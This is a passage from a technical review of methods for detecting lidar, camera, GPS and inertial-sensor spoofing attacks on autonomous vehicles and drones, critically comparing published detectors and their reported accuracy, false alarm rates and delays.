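The detectors described so far check each scan separately. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, which compares each scan with earlier ones. A network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict an overhead map of the scene, in which each cell has a label such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. 3D-TC2 then lays the object detector's boxes over this map and raises an alarm if most of the cells inside a car's box are not labelled as vehicle. A fake object that suddenly appears is missing from the earlier scans, so MotionNet usually labels the cells at its location as background.

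You and colleagues tested 3D-TC2 on 362 scans from nuScenes, another set of driving data, with a fake object about 8 metres ahead in each. It caught 98 per cent of the fake cars. For fake cyclists, the detection rate was 95 per cent with one object detector and 46 per cent with another. The higher rate overstates how well the method separates fake cyclists from real ones, because MotionNet gave the right label to less than 10 per cent of the cells in real cyclists' boxes, so a check that requires a majority would flag many real cyclists too. The researchers estimate the processing time at 24 milliseconds per scan, using published speeds for the neural networks.

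Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, avoid boxes altogether, since object detectors often draw them too loosely or around nothing. Their detector works in four steps:

1. A small network with six layers estimates how far each point has moved between two scans. The program trains it afresh for each pair.
2. The program uses these movements to shift the points of the last ten scans to where they should be now.
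3. It combines the shifted points with the new scan and groups neighbouring points into clusters.
4. It removes every cluster that contains an older point. The remaining clusters have no history, and the program raises an alarm if they exceed a threshold.

The network in the first step minimises this loss:

L = L_chamfer + 2 L_coherence

The first term sums the squared distances from each shifted point to the nearest point in the other scan, and from each point in that scan to the nearest shifted point. The second term grows when neighbouring points in the same cluster move differently. Without the second term, a fake object can attract points that belong to real objects and distort the estimated movement.

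Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with the two older detectors on nuScenes data, using fakes of up to 200 points. The last three columns show the share of fakes caught.

| Detector | False alarms | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
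| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO did no better than chance, although it had caught about 95 per cent of fake cars in its developers' test. One possible reason is that the lidar in nuScenes has 32 beams, half as many as the one in KITTI, so each object returns fewer points. The false alarm rates are also hard to compare, because Cho and colleagues count whole scans instead of objects. If a check wrongly flags 3 per cent of real objects, a scan with 20 objects has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

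ADoPT has the best figures, but Cho and colleagues apparently chose its clustering thresholds using the same data that produced them. They also used different thresholds for sparse fakes of up to 64 points, and with these ADoPT caught 85.4 per cent with 9.3 per cent false alarms. A defender would not know in advance which kind of fake to expect. At ten scans a second, a false alarm rate of 4.5 per cent would mean about 27 false alarms a minute.

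ADoPT is also too slow. It takes 2.1 seconds, and in that time a car at 15 metres per second travels more than 31 metres, far past a fake object that appeared 8 metres ahead. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87 per cent of the original accuracy.

The tests of both motion checks used fakes that appear in a single scan. A tracker that waits for six detections would ignore such a fake anyway. A fake that persists is more dangerous, and it becomes part of the history that the detector compares new scans with. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points as soon as the detector finds them, to keep them out of the history. This works only if the detector catches the fake when it first appears.

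### What newer lidars and attacks have changed

The limit of 200 false points comes from Sun and colleagues' experiments with one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a work-in-progress report (*WIP*, 2023), criticises earlier attack studies for testing only this model and ignoring the protections in newer ones. With pulse fingerprinting, for example, the lidar gives its pulses a pattern and rejects echoes without it. Newer lidars may also have more beams, so a real car nearby returns more points and a sparse fake stands out more clearly. Hau and colleagues expect a lidar with 128 beams to extend Shadow-Catcher's range beyond 10 metres.

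These improvements are less effective against attacks that hide objects. Most earlier experiments took place in controlled environments, but *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments designed for cars moving at high speed and attacks from a long distance. The paper's new removal attack can work even against lidars with pulse fingerprinting. A detector for a modern car should therefore check for missing objects as well as fake ones.

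Xiao, Pan and colleagues gave as one reason for leaving hidden objects out of their work that an attacker who wanted to hide something had to put a specially shaped object on the road in advance, could hardly choose the victim, and could probably use the object only once. An attacker with a laser does not face these restrictions, which weakens their argument.

Motion and shadow clues can also help to find hidden objects. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to notice an object that vanishes abruptly, but not one that was already hidden when the car approached. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, reverse the shadow check. Their program searches the scan for empty areas and works out where the object that caused each one must be. This is possible because an object still blocks the beams even if the object detector misses it.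 Hau and Demetriou report that the method matches shadows to objects with high accuracy and estimates the objects' distance precisely.

A laser attack may be harder to detect this way, because it can replace real echoes with false ones that land in the shadow and partly fill it. Empty areas also have harmless causes, so a program that treats every gap as a shadow could raise false alarms. Some of Shadow-Catcher's errors occurred where the lidar had recorded no points from the ground.

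None of these detectors was tested on both fake and hidden objects. Combining the two shadow checks would be a natural next step, since they use the same clue and share two researchers. Sato's team now also studies detection, and *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers it alongside the attacks. Tests on real vehicles would be especially useful, because the detection rates above come from fakes that researchers added to recorded or simulated scans. A 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps in research on car perception attacks.

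Some recent attacks do not fit the division into fake and hidden objects. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that disturbs a lidar's internal components without using a laser, so a detector cannot assume that false points come from a narrow beam. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an attack on a real robot that travels a long distance and estimates its position by matching lidar scans. The attack exploits places where this matching is vulnerable. A detector that checks only the boxes around objects could miss the resulting drift in the position estimate. To notice the drift, the robot would have to compare its lidar position with another source, such as GPS or its wheel sensors.

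## How do neural networks recognise a deceived camera?

A camera image contains no measured distances, so most lidar checks, such as counting the beams that pass through a fake car, have no direct equivalent for cameras. A picture of a pedestrian may also look just like a real pedestrian. Researchers therefore look for contradictions between an object's label and its movement, its surroundings, the views from other cameras, earlier frames or the output of a second network. The attacks they test range from a monitor on the back of a moving truck to altered pixels in a stored image, so the scores are hard to compare.

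### Movement that does not fit the label

In dashcam video, a car ahead tends to stay near the centre of the image, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts towards the edge as the camera approaches. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, use such differences to detect attacks that change an object's label. Their detector, PercepGuard, works not on the image but on the object's label and its track, the series of boxes that the tracker has linked. Four numbers describe each box: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. An LSTM processes the boxes in order and updates its memory after each one:

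g_t = R(b_t, g_(t−1))

Here b_t is the newest box, g_t is the updated memory and R is the trained network. A final layer turns the memory into a probability for each object class. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the most probable class differs from the object detector's label.

Suppose a pattern on the back of a car makes the object detector label it a pedestrian. The bounding box is still wide and still moves like a car's, so the LSTM classifies the track as a car, and its label differs from the detector's. The deception would be harder to detect from single frames, because a pedestrian in the middle of the image could be someone crossing in front of a waiting car.

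Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam videos, with five classes: bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. It classified 95 per cent of normal test tracks correctly, so the false alarm rate is 5 per cent per object and higher per scene. Merging similar classes, such as buses and trucks, should remove some of these false alarms.

Four or five frames were enough to reach this accuracy. Man and colleagues equate five frames with 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second. But their videos have only five frames a second, so the network needed almost a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, five frames would show about a sixth as much movement.

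The main attack test of PercepGuard used recorded videos with added patches, which were computed to make the object detector mistake a car for a pedestrian. The patches fooled the object detector for 83 to 93 per cent of cars, depending on patch size, and PercepGuard flagged at least 99.6 per cent of these misclassifications. It caught fewer attacks by people who knew how PercepGuard worked, unless it also received the speed of the car carrying the camera.

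The researchers then tested the attack on the road. They used either a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck or a projector in the car behind it to display computed patches or ordinary pictures of people and stop signs. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, which is also a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The researchers ran the street tests only at night, because sunlight would have washed out the images from both devices.

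For these drives, the network was trained on simulated traffic and took the car's speed from the dashcam's GPS. A production car should use its wheel sensors instead, because false GPS data could weaken the camera check. The road results do not include a false alarm rate, but it may have been well above 5 per cent. In a separate trial on the BDD100K videos, a network trained on simulated traffic wrongly flagged 17 per cent of normal tracks.

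PercepGuard did less well in a comparison in *Fight Fire with Fire* by Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), who developed a competing defence. Their software adds small patches to the image. One kind, the canary, is a picture of an object such as a zebra, made so fragile that an attacker's patch nearby stops the object detector from recognising it. The other kind, the woodpecker, counteracts the attacker's patch so that the detector finds the real object again.

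The comparison used 147 sequences in which a patch made the detector label a car as a pedestrian. PercepGuard reached an F1 score of 0.781, against 0.812 for the canary, 0.831 for the woodpecker and 0.834 for both together. The rates from PercepGuard's original test would give an F1 score of about 0.97 with equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences. But the competing defence also fell well short of the 0.964 from its developers' main tests, so these sequences were apparently hard for both methods. Feng and colleagues themselves call the results comparable.

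Their defence has a clearer advantage against patches that hide an object. PercepGuard cannot detect these attacks, because an object without a box has no track. A hiding patch usually leaves a box with a confidence score too low for the object detector to report, and the defence places its canary or woodpecker there. In the main tests, the canary and woodpecker together wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of normal images and took roughly 0.1 seconds per image.

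Checking labels is also a poor defence against attacks that change where an object seems to be. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed cardboard around a parked car, which made the position, size and heading of its lidar bounding box slightly wrong. The prediction module then forecast that the parked car would move into the road, and the approaching vehicle braked suddenly. The label "car" was correct throughout, and cars do pull out, so a check that compares an object's label with its movement may find no contradiction.

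An attack that slightly shifts the camera's bounding boxes could exploit the same gap. Man and colleagues suggest that PercepGuard might catch shifted boxes, since a fixed patch can hardly produce natural movement over time. This argument is weaker if a small error is enough to make the car brake. Members of the team have since studied attacks on tracking. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) validates an object by estimating its components.

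### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

Some self-driving systems use a single network to turn sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, so they produce no labels or bounding boxes that a separate detector could check. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied two such systems in the driving simulator CARLA and built a detector that needs only the camera images.

The researchers first measured how much camera attacks affect driving. Their score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. Without an attack, a driving system called Transfuser scored 100. They then blurred its images to imitate the effect of sound on a camera's stabiliser. With every frame blurred, the score fell to 0.13 and the car had 11 collisions. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still reduced the score to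 36. Brief faults may matter more in such a system because it has no separate tracking module to compensate for them.

These scores appear to come from one run per setting, and some are erratic. At its highest strength, simulated electromagnetic interference left the score at 100 when it affected every fourth frame, but cut the score to 21.6 when it affected only every eleventh. The distortion's position in the image may matter more than how often it occurs.

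The detector, AD², takes current images from the left, centre and right cameras, along with images from a twentieth of a second earlier. A convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One attention layer then compares the images across the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares them across the two moments. The last layer classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur, digitally added ghost objects, or coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference.

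Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another, all of which it classified correctly. CyberDet, the next-best detector in the test, was 98.1 per cent accurate and has about 20 times as many weights as AD².

To achieve this perfect score, AD² must have learned what each type of distortion looks like. The score is not evidence that it detects disagreement between images, because the attacks altered all the cameras at once, and three blurred views can still agree. Comparing successive frames would not be enough to identify attacks either. The data include clean images that follow attacked ones, labelled normal, and attacked images that follow clean ones, labelled as attacks, and the change is equally abrupt in both cases.

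The training data contained all three distortions, produced by the same simulation used in the test, so AD² might do much worse on an unfamiliar one. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that learns only from normal images, which detected blurred images but could not separate the other two attacks from normal driving. They did not test AD² against an attacker who knows about it.

None of the 1,780 normal samples triggered a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17 per cent. At 20 frames a second, that would mean about two false alarms a minute.

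### Two networks for the same image

Many driving systems process each image for several purposes. Besides the object detector, they may run a segmentation network, which marks the exact pixels that belong to each object. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the two outputs. A pair of detections matches if both networks give the object the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example by 50 per cent. The consistency score is

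C = 2 C_det C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

where C_det is the share of the object detector's finds that have a match and C_seg is the same share for the segmentation network. Suppose the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation network finds 8, and 7 match. C_det is then 0.70, C_seg is 0.88 and C is 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects and the segmentation network 12, with only 5 matches, C falls to 0.19. The software flags an image whose score is below a threshold.

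Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 BDD100K images. For each network, they computed an attack that changed pixels by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The area under the curve was above 85 per cent for every pair, above 95 per cent for most, and 99.9 per cent for the best. These figures do not show how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

The best pairs of networks had similar designs, even though an attack on one usually disrupted the other too. Each network then reported different non-existent objects in different places, so the score fell sharply. Networks with different designs disagreed more on normal images, which made attacks harder to distinguish from ordinary errors.

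Because the score covers the whole image, it may miss an attack on a single object. If both networks find the same 20 objects but disagree about one label, C is 0.95, which is higher than the 0.91 that one pair of networks averaged on clean images. A misread stop sign on a busy street could therefore pass unnoticed, although it may be the most important object in view. Comparing the networks' labels for each sign separately would avoid this problem.

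Nearly all the tests used stored images with altered pixels, which someone outside the car could not easily reproduce. The exception was a printed stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the object detector. As a test car approached from 50 metres, the detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found it, and the car's onboard computer logged an alarm. The result is encouraging, but one sign is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

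### Objects that look out of place

PercepGuard needs several frames to build a track, so it can miss a projected image that appears only briefly. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, showed that commercial driver-assistance systems reacted to such phantom images. A Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and braked again for a road sign embedded in a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second.

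Their detector is a committee of four small convolutional networks, each of which judges different evidence about the same object:

- The light network examines the object's brightness.
- The context network examines the surroundings, with the object itself masked out.
- The surface network looks for an unsuitable texture, such as bricks showing through a road sign.
- The depth network uses the apparent motion between frames to judge whether the object is flat against its background.

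Another network combines the four results so that the detector doesn't rely on a single clue, such as unusual brightness, which a real sign might also show in a car's headlights. In tests on road signs, the detector caught 99.4 per cent of phantoms with no false alarms.

Unlike PercepGuard, the committee checks only whether an object is physically there, not whether its label is right. It should therefore accept a real stop sign with a printed patch on it, even if the patch makes the object detector mislabel the sign.

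### Language models that check the scene

These detectors all look for contradictions that their designers chose. A language model can apply more general knowledge, for instance that stop signs do not move and rarely stand on motorways. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) presents HUDSON, a system that uses this knowledge.

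HUDSON collects the labels, positions and speeds of nearby objects from the driving software, along with the car's own movement, its lane, the weather and the type of road. It turns these data into a written description of several successive moments. It then prompts a language model to look for objects that do not belong in the location, movements that do not match the reported speeds, and sudden changes or disappearances. The model chooses an action, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and explains its choice. Song and colleagues use text rather than images because an attacker could use a pattern in front of the camera to directly mislead a model that takes images as input.

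The HUDSON tests in CARLA used 3,300 cases, each with four normal frames followed by three attacked ones. The table shows the results with GPT-4. A decision counts as safe if it avoids both a crash and an unnecessary stop.

| Attack | Detected | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | 100% | 100% |
| Remove an object | 100% | 100% |
| Add a vehicle | 96.7% | 100% |
| Add a stop sign | 90.0% | 13.3% |
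| Add a pedestrian | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| Move a vehicle into the car's path | 97.2% | 100% |
| Move a pedestrian into the car's path | 25.2% | 72.5% |
| Move a vehicle out of the car's path | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Move a pedestrian out of the car's path | 58.8% | 92.5% |

Unlike PercepGuard, which cannot detect removed objects, HUDSON caught every one because its description of the scene still contained their earlier positions. Detection did not always lead to a good decision. GPT-4 usually flagged a stop sign that appeared suddenly as suspicious, but its decision was still to stop. The worst result for safety involved the attack that makes a vehicle in the car's path appear to be in another lane, because the car may then drive into it.

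GPT-4 detected 83 per cent of attacks overall, compared with 74 per cent for Gemma-1.1-7B and 64 per cent for Llama-3-8B, two smaller open models. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 made safe decisions in 88 per cent of the attacks that moved objects, but the four rates in the table average 77.5 per cent.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 7 of 100 normal scenes. In five of them it labelled an empty road unrealistic, which a clearer prompt might prevent. In the other two, a fault in the simulator had changed a vehicle's identification number, so the data were inconsistent. Without the instructions, GPT-4 flagged no attacks and made a safe decision in only 14.5 per cent of cases.

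The test was also limited to attacks that began after several normal frames. GPT-4 made fewer safe decisions when Song and colleagues gave it fewer normal frames, so it may do worse against a false object that is present from the first frame.

Delay is the main obstacle to using HUDSON in a moving car. GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to reply, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 177 metres. Gemma took 2.4 seconds, in which the car travels 36 metres. These models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could detect or how fast they could respond. The vision-language GPS detector that Aldeen and colleagues described in 2026 needed only about half a second per query, though on a powerful server. Yu, Li and colleagues seek similar reasoning with less delay. In *PhySense*, they combine several kinds of reasoning to detect wrong labels and stress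 the need for real-time operation.

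## Can one detector cover all types of spoofing?

None of the detectors described so far protects every sensor on a vehicle, so an attacker who knows which sensor has no detector can target that one. Researchers have tried to protect more sensors either by training networks on several sensors or by looking for contradictions that very different attacks have in common. The second approach has produced the widest coverage so far, though mostly in simulation.

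### Three kinds of coverage

A claim that a detector covers all spoofing can mean three things. Sensor coverage means the detector can detect false data from any sensor the vehicle uses. Goal coverage means it can detect any effect the attacker might want, such as a false position, a ghost car, a hidden pedestrian or a misread sign. Coverage of unseen attacks means it also works on attacks missing from its training data.

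A detector that monitors a sensor may not catch every type of attack on it. CARLO, for example, detects fake cars added to lidar data but not real cars that an attacker has hidden. An attack on one sensor can also cause errors in how the vehicle uses another. In their 2022 survey, Xu, Han and colleagues point out that a false GPS position can cause a car to respond to the wrong traffic light, because the software uses the position to choose where in the camera image to look. A detector that examined only the image would miss this attack because the image itself is unaltered.

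Coverage of unseen attacks is the hardest kind to demonstrate because nobody has a complete list of attacks. The survey traced the possible paths from a sensor to the vehicle's final action and counted 103 ways to exploit them. Researchers had carried out 26 of these, but nobody had considered the other 77, most of which the survey described as easy to carry out with known techniques. The count also excludes pressure and magnetic sensors, which many drones use to measure height and heading. A detector's perfect score against seven kinds of attack therefore gives little assurance that it would detect other kinds.

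### The cost of separate detectors

The obvious solution is to install a detector for each sensor. Suppose a car has four, one each for GPS, IMU, lidar and camera, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal windows. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴ = 3.9 per cent

At two windows a second, the car would have almost five false alarms a minute instead of about one. A developer might need ten such detectors to cover several goals for each sensor, and that would raise the false-alarm rate to 9.6 per cent.

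To keep the total false alarm rate for four detectors at 1 per cent, the developer has to reduce each one's rate to about 0.25 per cent, which makes them less sensitive. In the earlier example of a car whose GPS displacement was 4 metres off, d² was 7.1, just above the threshold of 6.63 for a 1 per cent false alarm rate. At 0.25 per cent the threshold is about 9.1, so the same error would no longer raise an alarm.

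Real detectors are not fully independent. A rough road may set off several at once, so their false alarms overlap and the total is lower than 3.9 per cent, though never below 1 per cent. The developer could also require two detectors to agree before the system raises an alarm. With four independent detectors, that would reduce false alarms to 0.06 per cent, but the car would miss any attack that only one of them could detect.

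A single network with one score and one threshold avoids these added false alarms, but it can hide an attack that affects only a few channels. Suppose an autoencoder averages its reproduction error over 20 channels, each with a normal error of 1. If an attack raises the error in one channel to 5, the average rises only to 1.2, which may be within its ordinary variation. Using the largest error instead of the average would make the attack easier to detect but increase false alarms again, because the largest of 20 noisy values exceeds any given limit more often than a single value does.

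### Networks that learn from several sensors

A network can take data from several sensors and still cover attacks on only one. The network in *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* receives residuals from a Kalman filter that combines GPS, a stereo camera and an IMU, but it is designed to detect only GPS spoofing. After an alarm, the drone ignores GPS and navigates with the camera and IMU, which the paper describes as more secure because they are inside the drone. However, sound can still reach an IMU there and distort its readings. If false inertial data caused the large residuals, the drone might ignore accurate GPS data and navigate with the false inertial data.

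In *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, Tufekci and Tunc (2026) trained one network to recognise four kinds of attack. Its input is the stream of messages between a drone's flight controller and a small onboard computer, which contains commands and sensor readings. The software turns each message into 60 to 80 numbers, some of which describe what the drone is doing, such as taking off or landing. An LSTM takes 20 messages at a time and assigns one of five labels: normal, GPS spoofing, altered commands, replayed messages or flooding with traffic. The data came from a real drone, with ten runs for each label, and the GPS attacks used real radio signals instead of edited records.

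The network ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer small enough for the drone to carry, and classified 98.1 per cent of the test data correctly. It could still have misclassified many of the windows with rarer labels. With too little training, the same network had an accuracy of 80.8 per cent and an F1 score of 0.72, exactly what it would get if 81 per cent of windows had the same label and it gave that label to every window. The other four labels would then account for about 5 per cent of windows each. The final network misclassified 1.9 per cent of all windows, and if those errors were all on one of these four labels, it got about 40 per cent of that label's windows wrong.

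The choice of labels also limits coverage. Of the four attacks in the training data, only GPS spoofing falsifies sensor data, while the other three target communications. The network has to label every window as one of these attacks or as normal flight, so it cannot report an unknown kind of attack. It might classify false gyroscope data as GPS spoofing or as normal flight.

A network trained only on normal data doesn't have this restriction. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) describes such a detector and seven attacks in the CARLA driving simulator. Five of the attacks falsified sensor data:

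- noise in the images from an ordinary camera
- false signals from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames
- false distances from a depth camera
- ghost objects in lidar data
- a false GPS position.

The other two delayed sensor updates and altered steering commands, so they do not count as spoofing in the sense used here.

The detector, EfficientAD, consists of two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher turns each image into a set of features, and the student learns to produce the same features from normal images. The student usually matches the teacher less well on unfamiliar images, and the difference between their outputs is the anomaly score.

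For the ordinary camera, the average score was 0.00 in normal driving and 0.39 during an attack. This was an easy test, because the attack had turned 80 per cent of the pixels black or white. The event camera's averages were much closer together, at 0.61 in normal driving and 0.76 during an attack. Its scores in normal driving had a standard deviation of 0.12. If they follow a bell curve, a threshold with 5 per cent false alarms would be about 0.81. That is higher than the average attack score, so the detector would probably miss more than half of the attacked images. The study's main result, over 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 5 per cent false alarms, is hard to reconcile with these scores.

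The study also used several separate defences rather than one detector. Each of the two cameras had its own EfficientAD model, which received no data from other sensors. The researchers wrote separate checks for GPS, lidar and the depth camera. The GPS check, which compared the reported position with IMU data, was the most effective. When the ordinary camera was under attack, the car still strayed from its route with the image filter on, and it crashed in at least one run.

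A convincing test of joint learning would give one network the data from all sensors, leave every attack on one sensor out of the training data, and measure how many of those attacks the network caught. Tufekci and Tunc used a single network but did not leave any attack out of its training data, and the simulator study, which trained on no attacks, did not combine the sensors. Earlier results from training only on normal data are also mixed. The detectors that Sahu and colleagues and Rivera and colleagues trained this way each missed some kinds of attack.

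The learned drone controller in *ARMOR* is meant to tolerate attacks rather than detect them. The tests covered attacks on five sensors: GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and the downward-facing camera that measures drift. Some attacks added small errors that accumulated over time. The sensor coverage is broad, but the tests involved only one model of drone, and a controller that tolerates an attack does not necessarily warn anyone about it.

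### Finding the false sensor

A detector that covers several sensors has to identify which ones are being spoofed so that the vehicle can ignore their readings. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called DeLorean. After an existing detector raises an alarm, DeLorean identifies the spoofed sensors and replaces their data with estimates based on earlier readings. In the tests, the alarm came from PID-Piper, the LSTM-based system described earlier.

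To find the false sensors, DeLorean measures how much each quantity, such as position, speed, angle or altitude, changes from one reading to the next:

e_t = |x_t − x_(t−1)|

The largest acceptable change is

δ = median(e) + 3 × standard deviation(e)

where both values come from 15 to 25 normal missions with the same vehicle. On one drone, for example, δ was 5.2 metres for the height reported by GPS.

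DeLorean then uses a factor graph, a diagram that links each observed change to the sensor that could have caused it, to compute the probability that the sensor is false. Dash and colleagues call this causal analysis. Its rule counts a quantity as false if it changed by more than δ both between the last two readings and between the two before them. A fixed table then matches the false quantity to a sensor, such as angles to the gyroscope. Requiring two large changes prevents a single jolt from disabling a good sensor. On its own, the rule would probably miss a position that jumps once and then moves with the vehicle, as well as a drift that stays below δ at every reading. Other quantities, such as speed, may still reveal some of these attacks.

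Recovery takes four steps:

1. In normal operation, DeLorean stores the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. Dash and colleagues chose these lengths because their detector needed up to that long to notice a gradual GPS attack.
2. After an alarm, it discards the current window, which may contain false data, and goes back to the one before.
3. Starting from the last trusted state, it uses equations of motion and the commands sent since then to calculate where the vehicle should be now.
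4. It uses the calculated values in place of the false sensors and keeps the live readings from the others.

Dash and colleagues compared DeLorean with PID-Piper's recovery method and two others, SSR and LQR-O, on a simulated drone and ground robot. SSR replaces false readings with simulated ones, and LQR-O ignores all sensors after an alarm. The table shows the success rates, where success means the vehicle ended less than 10 metres from its destination.

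| Types of sensor attacked | SSR | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

PID-Piper worked perfectly against attacks on one sensor but failed completely against attacks on three, so testing only single-sensor attacks can greatly overstate a defence's coverage. DeLorean had the largest advantage over LQR-O when some sensors were still reliable. With one sensor spoofed, it lengthened the mission by 2.4 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for LQR-O. With all five sensor types spoofed, the two methods gave identical results because DeLorean had no trustworthy live readings left to use. Both could still complete most missions because the attacks worked only within 200 metres, so the vehicle relied on old data only briefly.

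With one to four types of sensor under attack, DeLorean identified the right sensors in 95 per cent of simulated cases on average, compared with 56 to 63 per cent for three methods that simply compared residuals. Dash and colleagues also argue that a separate diagnosis can cancel false alarms, because the detector and the diagnosis are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. This would be useful for any broad detector, but the evidence is limited. In 20 simulated flights in wind, DeLorean wrongly diagnosed an attack once, and the other methods did so three or four times. A difference of two or three flights could be chance, and a strong gust might cause errors in both the detector and the diagnosis.

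Dash and colleagues then tried DeLorean on three real drones and a ground robot, with attacks on up to five types of sensor (GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, barometer and magnetometer). None of the vehicles crashed. All missions succeeded with up to three types of sensor under attack, and 80 per cent succeeded with all five under attack. In three further simulations, the attacker varied the false data to delay the alarm. Two of these attacks got into the stored data, but they had moved the drone only 2.1 and 3.3 metres off course, and it recovered. In all the experiments, software added the errors to the readings, and the missions had no obstacles. DeLorean can therefore handle many combinations of false motion data, but not ghost cars or misread signs.

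*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) also connects detection with recovery. Its system treats each alarm as uncertain evidence and actively gathers more before selecting which sensors to rely on. It did much better than existing methods, especially in long attacks on several sensors, but the only test was a simulation of a cart balancing a pole.

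### Comparing reported data with the camera's view

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the attacker's goals instead of the sensors. A passenger looking out of the window can tell that the car has not suddenly moved to another street, even if GPS reports that it has. PhyScout automates this comparison using a camera and geometry, with no neural network in the check itself. It links seven attack goals to conflicts between the reported data and the camera view.

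| Attack goal | Spoofed sensor | Main conflict with the view |
|---|---|---|
| Report a distant position | GPS | Space tearing: the position jumps, but the view does not |
| Shift the position gradually | GPS | Space shifting: the view does not move as reported |
| Destabilise the vehicle | IMU | Space shifting |
| Create an obstacle | Lidar, camera, radar, ultrasonic sensor | Entity confusion: the reported objects do not match the view |
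| Hide an obstacle | Lidar, camera | Entity confusion |
| Change an object's label | Camera | Semantic confusion: the label does not match the object |
| Alter the lane markings | Camera | Semantic confusion |

A fifth conflict, flickering, occurs when the deception works in some frames but not others. It can help reveal hidden or mislabelled objects.

PhyScout first looks for keypoints, which are easily recognisable spots such as the corners of windows and signs. It compares a pixel with 16 others in a circle around it and treats it as a keypoint if 12 in a row differ enough from it in brightness. Each keypoint gets a 256-bit code that describes its surroundings. When the same keypoint appears in images taken from different places, PhyScout can calculate its 3D position and store it as a map point.

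For the next image, PhyScout uses the vehicle's estimated motion to predict where each map point should appear. The horizontal position in the image is

u = f × X / Z + c

where X is the point's distance to the right of the camera, Z is its distance ahead, f is the focal length in pixels and c is the centre of the image. The vertical position follows the same formula. PhyScout then pairs each predicted point with the nearby keypoint whose code is most similar. It adjusts the estimated position to fit the pairs as well as possible and averages the remaining mismatch.

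For example, suppose f is 1,000 pixels and a signpost is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. It appears 100 pixels to the right of the centre. Now suppose the car stands still while GPS reports that it has moved half a metre to the right. If the report were true, the signpost would be 1.5 metres to the right and appear at 75 pixels. The camera still shows it at 100, an initial mismatch of 25 pixels. If many points show similar mismatches, the reported motion is probably false.

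PhyScout interprets the mismatch differently for each attack:

- For a sudden false position, it raises an alarm if the reported position jumps but the map points still match the image.
- For a gradual shift, it raises an alarm if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.
- For a ghost obstacle, it assigns the obstacle's reported distance to the keypoints inside its box. Because these points really belong to the background, the mismatch is large.
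- For a hidden obstacle, it predicts where the box from the previous frame should be. If the box has disappeared but the keypoints there still match, it raises an alarm.
- For a changed label, it raises an alarm if the object's label changes but its keypoints still match.

The last two rules work only if the object detector was right in an earlier frame. If an attack hides or mislabels an object from the moment it comes into view, PhyScout has no correct box or label for comparison. The object detector's ordinary mistakes could also trigger these rules. Object detectors often lose a real object for a frame or two, and the box disappears while the keypoints stay, as in a hiding attack. Waiting for several missed frames would reduce these false alarms but delay the detection of real attacks.

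### How broad the tests were

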